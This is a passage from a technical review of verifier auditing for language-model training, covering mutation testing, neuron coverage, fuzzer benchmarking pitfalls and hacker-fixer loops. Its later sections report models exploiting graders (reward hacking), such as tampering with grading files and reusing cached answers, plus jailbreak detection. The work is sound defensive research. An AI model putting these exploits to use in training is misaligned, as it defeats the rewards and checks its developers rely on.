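The study scored the suites in two ways. The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite kills, while the normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite runs. If a program has 1,000 mutants, a suite that runs 500 of them and kills 400 has a raw score of 0.40 and a normalised score of 0.80. A suite that runs 600 and kills 420 reaches more code but tests it less thoroughly, so its raw score is slightly higher, at 0.42, but its normalised score is lower, at 0.70.

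The table shows the correlations with line coverage, measured by Kendall's τ, when suites of all sizes are pooled. Kendall's τ compares every pair of suites. A τ of 0.8 means that the suite with higher coverage also has the higher score in 90% of pairs.

| Program | Line coverage of the developers' full suite | Correlation with raw score | Correlation with normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 67% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
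| Closure | 76% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 27% | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 54% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 91% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Larger suites have higher coverage and kill more mutants, so suite size could explain much of the correlation between the two. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlations always fell, generally to moderate levels for the raw score and low levels for the normalised one. For Joda Time they fell to about zero, while for Apache POI the correlation with the raw score stayed between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Stricter kinds of coverage made little difference, because suites that ranked high on one kind ranked high on the others.

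The study reports two limitations. Few of the suites reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship. The study also assumed that any mutant the full suite missed behaved identically to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants.

Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), a reply that questions the practice of fixing suite size. Chen and colleagues point out that developers write tests to exercise more of the program, not to reach a certain number of tests, and the suite grows as a result. Holding size constant therefore removes much of the variation in coverage that the study is supposed to measure. They contrast the 2014 result with that of another 2014 study, which compared existing suites across 250 Java projects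 and found a strong correlation between line coverage and the share of mutants killed.

Their statistical objection concerns studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular fault. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests detect the fault. A suite containing a random tenth of the tests misses all 23 with probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so 91% of such suites detect the fault. When the outcome is nearly always the same, even a perfect measure of quality can't correlate strongly with it. Here the maximum correlation is about 0.56 instead of 1. This objection applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of many mutants each suite killed.

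Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests. For each of 231 real faults, they drew the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage. The resulting suites detected more faults than random suites of the same size. They also did at least as well as suites chosen to kill more mutants, but only until coverage reached its maximum. After that, no remaining test could raise coverage, but unkilled mutants could still be used to choose tests. The best strategy was to use coverage first and then switch to mutants.

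Both findings fit the first-number checker. Coverage is a good reason to try "none" and "8" after "7", but it runs out after three responses. With a verifier this short, every serious audit executes all the code, and the audits differ only in how thoroughly they test it. The normalised score comes closest to measuring that difference, and its correlation with coverage was usually low once size was fixed. (Researchers also use coverage to rank fuzzers against each other, which raises further problems.)

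### Neuron coverage for judge models

For a language-model judge, the obvious replacement for code coverage is a measure of activity inside the model. *DeepXplore* (2017), a system for testing neural networks, introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. This share depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% (4/6) at a threshold of 0 and 17% (1/6) at 0.75.

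Unlike code coverage of a model, neuron coverage doesn't reach its maximum after one input. In the DeepXplore experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. It was still unclear whether activating more neurons exposes more errors.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage on eight image models. They started from two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image until the model misjudges it, and added a term that rewards the attack for activating a wider range of neurons. Varying the settings gave 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher: 44 of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative.

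The design may explain part of the negative result, since an attack that has to activate more neurons has less freedom to pursue errors. But a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage faces the same trade-off. The loss of naturalness would be a particular problem when testing a judge, because a policy is unlikely to write unnatural responses. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the errors people credited to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search that accompanied it.

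Newer work on language models is a little more favourable. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied several versions of neuron coverage to models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They altered correctly classified texts, making some changes that caused the model to err and others of a similar size that left its answer unchanged. Adding the error-causing texts to a test suite raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones. Coverage was much better at measuring variety, correctly ranking suites by how evenly they represented the categories of text in 30 of 33 comparisons.

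Ren and colleagues also used neuron coverage to guide a fuzzer. Starting from 1,000 texts and given 10,000 tries each, random mutation produced 1,589 error-causing texts, guidance by the original neuron coverage produced 1,604, and guidance by a combination of three versions produced 2,045. At the same rate, random mutation would have produced 2,045 in about 12,900 tries, so the combination saves time only if measuring the neurons adds less than about 29% to the time each try takes. The paper gives no running time for random mutation, so we can't tell whether it does.

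A more elaborate measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses the spread of each neuron's outputs and how different neurons' outputs vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a developer adds tests. If two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Counting only inputs that raise NLC makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, changing the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't show what share of a judge's behaviour the tests have reached.

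Neuron activity contains information about unusual inputs. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a classifier using it distinguished ordinary requests from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with 93.61% accuracy. A similar classifier might flag suspicious responses submitted to a judge. But recognising a kind of attack that researchers have already collected doesn't measure how many kinds remain to be found.

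### Counting requirements, exploit classes and responses

A developer can count the requirements in the task's specification instead of lines or neurons. For each requirement, the audit needs at least one response that breaks it and satisfies the others. In the problem above, the response must give a single final answer, and that answer must be 7. "The answer is 7 or 8" breaks the first requirement, and "7 was my first guess; the answer is 8" breaks the second. The first-number checker wrongly accepts both, so these two tests reveal errors that code coverage missed.

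In a sample of rewarded attempts from a public training set, Rajan found that two of the nine confirmed wrong fixes came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the reported problem earned the full reward. Rajan also examined 22 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, most of them chosen because their tests check few of the stated requirements. Of 142 leaderboard attempts that passed again when Rajan replayed them, four were wrong. So even on tasks with many unchecked requirements, most passing attempts were not shown to be wrong.

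One of the wrong attempts shows how this measure can mislead. The task was to write a program that draws random samples from a given distribution. The attempt failed on skewed distributions, but the verifier tested it only on a standard normal distribution, which is symmetrical. A checklist would have marked "draws correct samples" as tested. Counting requirements also misses errors that appear only when two requirements interact, and any requirements missing from the specification.

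Another option is to count the classes of exploit found, from a list such as Ray's eleven bugs or General Reasoning's six classes of reward hack. Finding the same bug repeatedly then doesn't raise the count. Ray ran an adaptive fuzzer that kept the responses on which the loose and strict verifiers disagreed and mutated them further. After one round, every response it generated was a candidate exploit, up from 51% for the math verifier, 89% for tool calls and 53% for code. All of these responses might exploit one bug, so the higher rate doesn't show that the search was thorough. The judge repairs described earlier also depended more on the variety of training strings than on their number.

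A list of exploit classes can't include an exploit that nobody has imagined, and the percentage covered depends on how finely the author divides the list. Splitting one well-tested class into five raises measured coverage without any new tests. Marking a class as covered after one failed attempt is also misleading, since another exploit of the same class may work.

A third measure estimates how much of the policy's output belongs to groups of responses that the audit has examined. The developer samples responses from the policy, groups them by how they reach their answer, and applies a simple statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. If 12 groups appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 accepted responses, the chance that the next accepted response belongs to a new group is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Strange inputs that only a fuzzer would produce don't inflate this measure, because it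 is based on what the policy writes.

Like any audit of a policy, the estimate goes out of date when the policy changes. It also depends on how the developer groups responses. If they are grouped by wording, an exploit that reads like an honest solution will fall into a group already approved in the audit. A share of 1.2% is small for an audit, but it amounts to thousands of responses in a training run with hundreds of thousands.

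### Damaging a correct solution

A developer can also turn mutation testing on the verifier. In ordinary mutation testing, the tests should fail on a damaged program. A verifier is itself a test of the policy's work, so it should reject a damaged copy of the reference solution. The mutation score is

(damaged solutions rejected) / (damaged solutions that are really wrong).

In the earlier leap-year task, for example, the reference solution returns "false" if the year is not divisible by 4. Otherwise it returns "true" if the year is not divisible by 100. For the remaining years, it returns whether the year is divisible by 400. The verifier tests 2000, 2023 and 2024. The solution returns at a different step for each, so the three tests together execute every line and branch.

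| Change to the reference solution | Verdict | A year that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Last step always returns "false" | Rejected | 2000, already tested |
| Second step returns "false" instead of "true" | Rejected | 2024, already tested |
| Last step always returns "true" | Accepted | 1900 |
| 4 becomes 2 | Accepted | 2022 |
| 400 becomes 200 | Accepted | 1800 |
| 100 becomes 50 | Accepted | None |

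The last change has no effect, because any year divisible by both 4 and 50 is also divisible by 100. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant, and it shouldn't count as a failure because the verifier is right to accept it. The verifier rejects two of the five wrong solutions, so its mutation score is 40% despite complete coverage. Each wrong solution it accepts also points to a test the developer should add.

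Rajan applied the idea to the outputs of scientific tasks, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A simple program, which used no language model, damaged the reference outputs of 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science in 780 ways. It scaled them, added noise, shuffled rows, cut them short, or replaced values with constants, infinities or "not a number", then ran each damaged output through the task's real verifier.

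Five of the verifiers accepted output that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision, and thirty-five did not. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. Its task asked for the locations of certain optimal points, but an output in which every location was "not a number" earned the full reward. Another accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large.

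Language-model attackers had missed all five. Single attempts to cheat, with and without access to the tests, hacked none of them. A more capable attacker had up to an hour per task and instructions to try at least three kinds of attack, but it earned no reward on the four of these tasks it finished. Rajan's explanation is that attackers look for shortcuts, while mutation finds loose tolerances and fields the verifier never reads. For example, an attacker with no map gains little from a verifier that accepts a map 34% too large, because the attacker would still have to produce the map.

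A policy in training may gain more. If its attempt to solve the task contains an error of scale, a loose verifier will reward the error, much as weak tests rewarded ordinary mistakes in Zhang's experiments. Nobody has trained a policy on these five tasks, so we don't know whether one would learn to make such errors more often.

This kind of mutation searches only near a correct solution. No small change to a correct program would replace the function that tests it, so a verifier with that loophole could have a perfect mutation score. The score also rises if the developer includes many crude mutants that any verifier would reject. Someone still has to decide which outputs are wrong. Rajan repaired four of the five verifiers so that they rejected every damaged output on the list and still accepted the reference. Repairing the fifth, which accepted the enlarged map, requires an expert to decide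 how much error the scientific method allows.

The easiest way for a verifier to get a perfect score is to reject everything except an exact copy of the reference solution. Such a verifier would be useless for training, since it would also reject every correct solution written differently. A mutation test therefore also needs changes that leave the solution correct, such as Xin's reformatted answers, and the verifier should accept them all.

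## How far can published comparisons of fuzzers be trusted?

A developer who wants to fuzz a verifier can choose among hundreds of published techniques, and most come with an experiment in which the new fuzzer beat an older one. These experiments usually show that a fuzzer finds bugs, but they are much weaker evidence that it finds more than other fuzzers do, because the result often depends on the number of runs, the seeds, the time limit, the programs tested and how the researchers counted bugs.

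### AFL against AFLFast

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 and found problems in every evaluation. To see whether the problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 processor hours to compare AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that divides its time differently among saved inputs. They tested both on five programs, generally with at least 30 runs of 24 hours each.

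A single run could be badly misleading. On nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs the order reversed, with medians of 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. Yet 17 of the 32 papers didn't report how many runs they made, which probably means they made only one. Comparisons of averages also need a significance test. On the image converter gif2png, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 30 runs each.

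The seeds mattered as much as the fuzzer. The table shows median crashes after 24 hours.

| Program | Fuzzer | Starting from an empty file | Starting from one valid file |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm | AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| FFmpeg | AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg | AFL without coverage feedback | 0 | 5,000 |

The result of a fuzzer comparison can depend on the seeds, the input files the fuzzers start from. AFLFast's large lead over AFL on nm vanished when both started from a valid file. On FFmpeg, coverage feedback looks essential with one choice of seed and harmful with another. Most of the 32 papers surveyed in "Evaluating Fuzz Testing" used non-empty seeds, but many gave no details of them.

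The time limit could also reverse a result. When AFL and AFLFast were run on nm with three existing files as starting inputs, AFLFast led after six hours, with a median of four crashes to AFL's zero. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to eight. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who stopped at either point could have published a confident conclusion.

### How 57,142 crashes became nine bugs

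All these figures count crashing inputs, and many inputs can trigger the same bug. If a program crashes on any name longer than 100 characters, a fuzzer can produce endless long names that all trigger that one bug. Researchers therefore remove duplicates, usually with one of two shortcuts.

AFL's shortcut compares the code that each crashing input executes. It counts a crash as unique if the run includes a jump between blocks of code that no earlier crashing run made, or lacks one that every earlier crashing run made. Suppose a program checks whether its input starts with "a" and then crashes from the same bug either way. AFL counts two unique crashes for that one bug.

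The other shortcut, the stack hash, uses the list of functions that were still running when the program crashed. The researcher turns the last few functions on the list, often three to five, into a short code and counts crashes with the same code as one bug. This can also split a single bug if the program reaches the faulty function by several routes, and it can merge different bugs. For example, if two functions corrupt a piece of text in different ways and the program crashes only later when it prints the text, both crashes may get the same code.

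Klees and colleagues measured these errors on cxxfilt, a tool that decodes the names in compiled C++ programs. Their runs produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classified as unique. They built 812 later versions of the program and, for each input, found the first version that it no longer crashed. They counted all the crashes fixed by the same repair as one bug. Nine bugs caused nearly all the crashes.

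In a single run, one bug could account for about 500 of the crashes that AFL counted as unique. Stack hashes reduced this to about 46, still a large overcount. About 16% of the hashes also matched crashes from more than one bug. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a bug in a run shared its hash with another bug, so removing duplicates would have discarded the evidence.

Counting bugs instead of "unique" crashes also changed the comparison between AFLFast and AFL. On cxxfilt, AFLFast found significantly more "unique" crashes, but its small lead in bugs was not statistically significant. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that variation between runs might also look different if they had counted bugs throughout.

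The same method of counting works for a verifier. Ray's loose JSON verifier had accepted 437 wrong tool calls, and five repairs made it reject all of them, so by this count the fuzzer had found five errors.

### Planted bugs, real bugs and a shared service

If researchers know in advance which bugs a program contains, they don't have to guess which crashes are duplicates. LAVA-M, a popular set of test programs, consists of four small Unix utilities with deliberately planted bugs. Three contain a few dozen bugs each, and the fourth contains more than 2,000. Each bug prints an identifying message when an input triggers it.

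The bugs planted in the LAVA-M benchmark were too much alike, because every one depended on a particular 32-bit value. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) describes a fuzzer that did extremely well on it. The fuzzer searched by gradient descent, which improves an input in small calculated steps, but it also had a feature that extracted such values from the program. A later analysis concluded that this older technique explained most of the success and that gradient descent had contributed little.

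Magma uses real bugs instead. Its builders took 138 bugs from the history of nine open-source programs, put them back into recent versions, and added a check for each bug that reports when an input triggers it. This is more realistic, but *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) points out that known bugs favor the fuzzers that originally found them. A fuzzer gets no credit for being good at finding bugs that everyone else missed. Putting many old bugs into one version can also let one bug hide another.

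Separate experiments also take a lot of processor time and are inconsistent, and Google runs a service called FuzzBench to address both problems. Comparing five fuzzers on 23 programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each fuzzer on each program, takes 55,200 hours of processor time. Researchers can submit a fuzzer, and Google tests it for free against others on the same real programs. FuzzBench can count bugs, but because bugs are rare, it mainly ranks fuzzers by code coverage.

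### Coverage that correlates with bugs but ranks fuzzers differently

Böhme and colleagues tested whether coverage is an adequate substitute for bugs found when comparing fuzzers. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. They sorted the 341,595 bug reports into 235 distinct bugs, first automatically and then by hand, rather than rely on known bugs. In seven of the programs, no fuzzer found a bug.

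Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together as runs progressed, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage had an agreement of only 0.50 with their ranking by bugs found, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

These results are compatible because the correlation follows fuzzers over time, while the agreement compares one fuzzer with another. In this invented example, each cell gives the branches covered and the bugs found:

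| Fuzzer | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 23 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 branches, 1 bug | 5,200 branches, 2 bugs | 5,400 branches, 3 bugs |
| B | 4,800 branches, 1 bug | 5,000 branches, 3 bugs | 5,300 branches, 5 bugs |
| C | 4,600 branches, 0 bugs | 4,900 branches, 2 bugs | 5,200 branches, 4 bugs |

For every fuzzer, more coverage comes with more bugs, so the correlation within each row is 1. After 23 hours, however, the order by coverage is A, B, C and the order by bugs is B, C, A. For *n* fuzzers, if *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks, the agreement is

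1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here the differences are 2, 1 and 1, which gives 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Choosing by highest coverage would select the fuzzer that found the fewest bugs.

In the real data, even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both coverage and bug finding, the one with better coverage was worse at finding bugs on about 11% of programs. One likely reason is that fuzzers reached most of their final branch coverage in the first 15 minutes. They often found later bugs by running the same code on different data.

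Four years later, Böhme co-wrote a follow-up, *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found another reason: rankings based on bugs are themselves unstable. The team repeatedly split a set of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used the earlier FuzzBench data and a new experiment of similar size on Magma.

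| Measure used on each half | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on both | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half predicted the ranking by bugs on the other half better than bugs did. A formula from psychological testing gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between coverage and bugs comes from noise. Two noisy measures of the same quality can be expected to agree no better than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For FuzzBench that limit is √(0.84 × 0.37), or about 0.56. The observed agreement, 0.63, is above the limit, so noise could account for all of the disagreement. On Magma the limit is 0.68 and the observed agreement is 0.61, which leaves room for a small real difference between the measures. Both calculations are imprecise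 because each experiment had only eight or nine fuzzers.

Coverage therefore looks like a better way to rank general-purpose fuzzers than the 2022 result suggested. This doesn't extend to verifiers, where many errors are missing checks that coverage can't detect. When Madadi and colleagues ranked fuzzers by the bugs they found in one FuzzBench program and then in another, the average agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, which is close to random. A comparison of two search methods on one verifier may be just as poor a guide to how they compare on another.

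### How the choice of programs and seeds affects the winner

Wolff and colleagues measured how much the choice of test programs and seeds affects a fuzzer's ranking. They ran four fuzzers on 11 FuzzBench programs, and in each of 24 runs they gave every fuzzer the same new random set of seeds. From the smallest program to the largest, AFL++ rose by about one place out of four, while LibFuzzer, another widely used fuzzer, fell by about one. LibFuzzer also did relatively worse when the seeds already covered more of the program. A researcher could therefore unintentionally favor either fuzzer through the choice of programs.

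The comparison on lcms, a color management library, depended heavily on where the seeds came from. A randomly chosen AFL run covered more code than a randomly chosen LibFuzzer run 85% of the time when the seeds came from earlier LibFuzzer runs, but less than 1% of the time when they came from earlier AFL runs. A fuzzer probably gains less from seeds produced by its own earlier runs because they already cover the code it reaches easily.

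Averages over many programs hide these differences. In one FuzzBench experiment with 11 fuzzers and 23 programs, most fuzzers had an average rank between 4.5 and 6.5, although individual programs often had a clear winner. Wolff and colleagues also mention concerns that AFL++, which had been tested in more than 100 FuzzBench experiments in two years, had become overfitted to the benchmark's programs.

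### Eight published fuzzers, checked again

Six years after the 2018 advice, *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a random 150 of 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading conferences. Most used runs of at least 23 hours, but 63% reported no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Eight papers gave some fuzzers more computing resources than others. In four of these, the new fuzzer got preparation time that didn't count towards its time limit.

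Some of the statistical tests could not have found a significant difference. The most common one, the Mann–Whitney test, uses only the order of the results. With three runs of each fuzzer, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results between two identical fuzzers, and in two of them one fuzzer wins every comparison. Even that outcome has a 10% probability of arising by chance, so three runs can never meet the usual 5% standard. In 15% of the papers, researchers used this test with five runs or fewer.

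Papers also cite new vulnerabilities as evidence that a fuzzer is useful in practice, usually by listing their CVEs, the identifiers in a public catalog of security flaws. Schloegel and colleagues traced 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid. The remaining 26% were still confidential, so nobody could check them.

The researchers then examined eight fuzzers in detail and tried to rerun their experiments:

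| Fuzzer | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| MemLock | Found three bugs on three programs, against AFL's four, despite many more "unique" crashes. Its crashes on another program appeared only under a lowered memory limit that the paper didn't mention. |
| SoFi | Could not be rerun because essential code was missing. Developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities it claimed in current browser engines. |
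| DARWIN | Had the highest median coverage on 4 of 18 programs, compared with 15 of 19 in the paper. A version that chose its mutation settings at random did about as well. |
| FuzzJIT | Covered 2% to 12% less code than its rival Fuzzilli, instead of 16% to 33% more. |
| EcoFuzz | Found more of what AFL calls paths, but covered fewer branches than AFL on all three programs. |
| PolyFuzz | In the released files for one program, its seeds covered 814 edges and a rival's covered 218. Its designers said they had originally given every fuzzer the same seeds. |
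| Firm-AFL | Ran on only 8 of 11 targets. The results partly matched the paper, but the older method did better on one target. |
| FishFuzz | Its lead over AFL++ on cxxfilt was 8.44% when measured with its own version of the program and 1.69% with a standard one. |

These results don't show how often fuzzing papers fail to reproduce, because Schloegel and colleagues picked papers whose experiments had caught their attention. They also couldn't always explain a failure. They suspect that the original FuzzJIT comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but FuzzJIT's designers did not reply.

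### Errors in the measuring tools

Shared services remove many of these faults, but they can introduce their own. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026), in *The Things That Count*, found that FuzzBench had reported about 18 quintillion executions of one branch in the database program SQLite. To save time, the measuring tool doesn't count every branch. It calculates the count for one outcome of a condition by subtracting the count for the other outcome from the total. Several parts of SQLite had updated a counter at the same moment and lost an increment, so the subtraction was 1,534 − 1,535. The tool can't store −1, so it recorded the enormous positive number, which made a branch that had never run look covered.

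FuzzBench also runs some fuzzers' record-keeping files through the target program as if they were test inputs, which can credit a fuzzer with code it never reached. Holl and colleagues have published a plan to measure the effect of such faults, but not yet the results, so it is unclear whether any ranking would change.

Fixing a fuzzer's random numbers doesn't always make its runs identical either. According to *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, running times vary slightly with the load on the computer. Because fuzzers in the AFL family favor fast inputs, a tiny delay can change which input the fuzzer picks next, and the runs then diverge. A developer can therefore repeat an audit exactly with a simple fuzzer that ignores running time, but not with AFL++ in its normal configuration.

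### What the weak comparisons leave intact

Most of these criticisms concern which fuzzer is better. They don't cast doubt on bugs that developers have confirmed and fixed, and fuzzers have found many thousands of those. Google's continuous fuzzing covers more than 1,200 open-source projects, and the developers of web browsers and the Linux kernel use fuzzers routinely. Even AFLFast's original results roughly held up under their original conditions. Klees and colleagues weakened the claim that AFLFast was better in general, but not the evidence that it found crashes.

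For verifiers, too, confirmation by a reliable oracle is enough to justify repairing an exploit, however the search method that found it compares with others. The record of published fuzzer comparisons is a reason for caution about claims that one search method is better than another, or that a search was thorough because its method had won such a comparison.

Language models make some of the old errors easier to make. Magma's bugs and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training and appear to discover bugs it has memorized. A fair comparison would also count any work the model does before the fuzzer starts, such as writing seeds or analyzing the target's code, as part of the budget. It would test an ordinary fuzzer with the same seeds to separate the model's contribution from that of the search.

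### Errors to look for in any search for faults

The left column of this table lists errors that have distorted or could distort a fuzzer comparison. The right column restates each error as a question about a search of a verifier.

| Error | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Too few runs | How many times did each method run, and how much did the number of errors found vary? |
| Counting inputs instead of bugs | How many separate repairs does it take to stop all the exploits? |
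| Merging different bugs | After each repair, do any exploits in the same group still work? |
| Stopping too early | Was either method still finding new errors when it stopped? |
| Unequal or undisclosed seeds | Did all methods start from the same responses, and does the result hold with a different set? |
| Hidden extra resources | Does the budget include preparation, model calls and human work? |
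| A weak or outdated baseline | Does the method beat a current version of its rival, and a version of itself with the new feature replaced by random choice? |
| A measure that favors one method | Did the same independent tool score every method? |
| Unrealistic conditions | Did the verifier run with the settings and limits that training will use? |
| Too few or too familiar targets | How many verifiers did the researchers test, and had they tuned the method on any of them? |
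| Unconfirmed findings | Who checked that each accepted response was wrong, and how many reports did they reject? |

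## What would justify the claim that a verifier has been hardened?

A hardened verifier should reject exploits it used to accept and still accept legitimate solutions. In the strongest published evidence, automated repair greatly reduces the success of attackers that can't read the verifier's code, but attackers that can read it still often succeed. What either result implies for training depends on who attacked, how often, and how success was judged.

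### A loop of attacks and repairs

Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to harden the verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks against stronger models. Their system first separates the verifier from the agent. It runs a reference solution and uses the files that change to list which outputs to copy into a fresh container for grading. The agent can then no longer alter the verifier, though it can still tamper with any file on the list.

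Next comes the hacker-fixer loop. Luna plays both roles, and as the attacker it can read the verifier's source code. When an attack works, Luna writes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if it passes three checks, or gates:

- A reviewer model confirms that the repair doesn't weaken the tests or change the task.
- Every stored legitimate solution still passes.
- A model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier can still solve the task.

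The next round attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, then made three attempts per task under each condition:

| Version of the verifiers | Attacks without the source | Attacks with hints about known exploits | Attacks with the source | Legitimate attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
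| Separated and repaired | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation explains most of the improvement against attackers without the source, and the loop explains nearly all of the improvement against attackers with it. With both in place, Opus with the source still hacked 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. On 155 tasks from SETA, Opus's success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without the source and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the source.

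### Repeated search or a single repair

Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier, within a limit of 45 attempts, and had the model write a single repair to block them all. With the same checks on repairs, Opus with the source then succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The loop had the same maximum number of attacks but could make many more repairs, and it cost about six times as much ($1.45 per task, against $0.24). The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of searching again after each repair from the effect of the larger budget.

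The KernelBench program described earlier, which computed correct results only when the verifier checked them, shows why it can help to search again after a repair. Once the verifier checked the output of every timed run, the next attack computed the right answer once and reused it, which worked because the runs all had the same input. Each run then needed a new input. The second exploit had been available all along, but an attacker had little reason to look for it while the first one worked.

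The loop was still making progress when it stopped. On Terminal-Bench, Opus's success rate with the source fell from 76.8% after two rounds to 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, report that an earlier version of the loop cut the success rate of known exploits on KernelBench from 62% to 0%. They gave 15 publicly reported strategies to Gemini 3.1 Pro, collected 133 attacks, and scored those same attacks against each version of the verifier, so the attacks could not adapt to the repairs. All the attacks were on one task, although the tasks in that part of KernelBench share their grading code. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, whose verifiers differ more, the success rate fell less, from 50% to 39% with hints and from 39% to 17% without them.

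Zeng and colleagues' later KernelBench results show that a verifier can block every known exploit and still be exploitable. After hardening, Opus failed to exploit the verifiers in every attempt on 53 tasks, with or without hints. When it could read the source code, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts on the same verifiers.

### What a failed attack is worth

The newer loop can label a verifier robust after three failed attacks in a row, provided it has already accepted a repair and no attack on the current version has earned the target reward. Three failures are very weak evidence. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, *n* attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

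*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*. The last column below applies the bound to the earlier example of a 204,800-rollout training run.

| Failures without a success | 95% upper bound on *p* | Expected exploits in 204,800 rollouts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 129,000 |
| 49 | 5.9% | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2,000 |
| 614,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

If an exploit works one time in five, a three-attempt test would miss it about half the time. Even 614,000 failed attempts would not rule out an exploit during training, because they would still be consistent with one expected exploit per run, which means a 63% chance of at least one. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, a developer would need about 12 million failed attempts.

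The last column also assumes that the failures are independent samples from the policy the developer intends to train, on the prompts it will receive. If an attacker fails 300 times, the bound applies only to that attacker. A model told to cheat will usually find exploits more often than one trying to solve the task, so the attacker's failures are encouraging, but no formula converts its success rate into the policy's. The attempts may also not be independent, because each new attack in the earlier loop could draw on the record of previous failures.

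The calculation also depends on how many exploits the oracle detects. If it detects only half, the true rate could be twice the bound. Sampling 614,000 responses from models as small as those in Deng and colleagues' experiments would take about 290 GPU-hours at the speed of those runs. Long agent tasks would take far more compute because each attempt needs its own container.

Pooling attempts from many tasks gives a tighter bound, but only on the average success rate. Opus failed all 159 attempts on KernelBench when it had neither the source nor hints, which implies an average success rate of at most 1.9%. Each task had only three attempts, so the bound for any single task is still 63%.

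### Estimating what the search has not seen

A developer can also apply the Good–Turing estimate, described earlier, to a search that found no exploits. If 14 classes of response appear exactly once in a sample of 2,000, the estimated chance that the next response belongs to an unseen class is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. The reason is that if we set aside each response in turn, exactly 14 of the 2,000 belong to a class that doesn't appear among the other 1,999.

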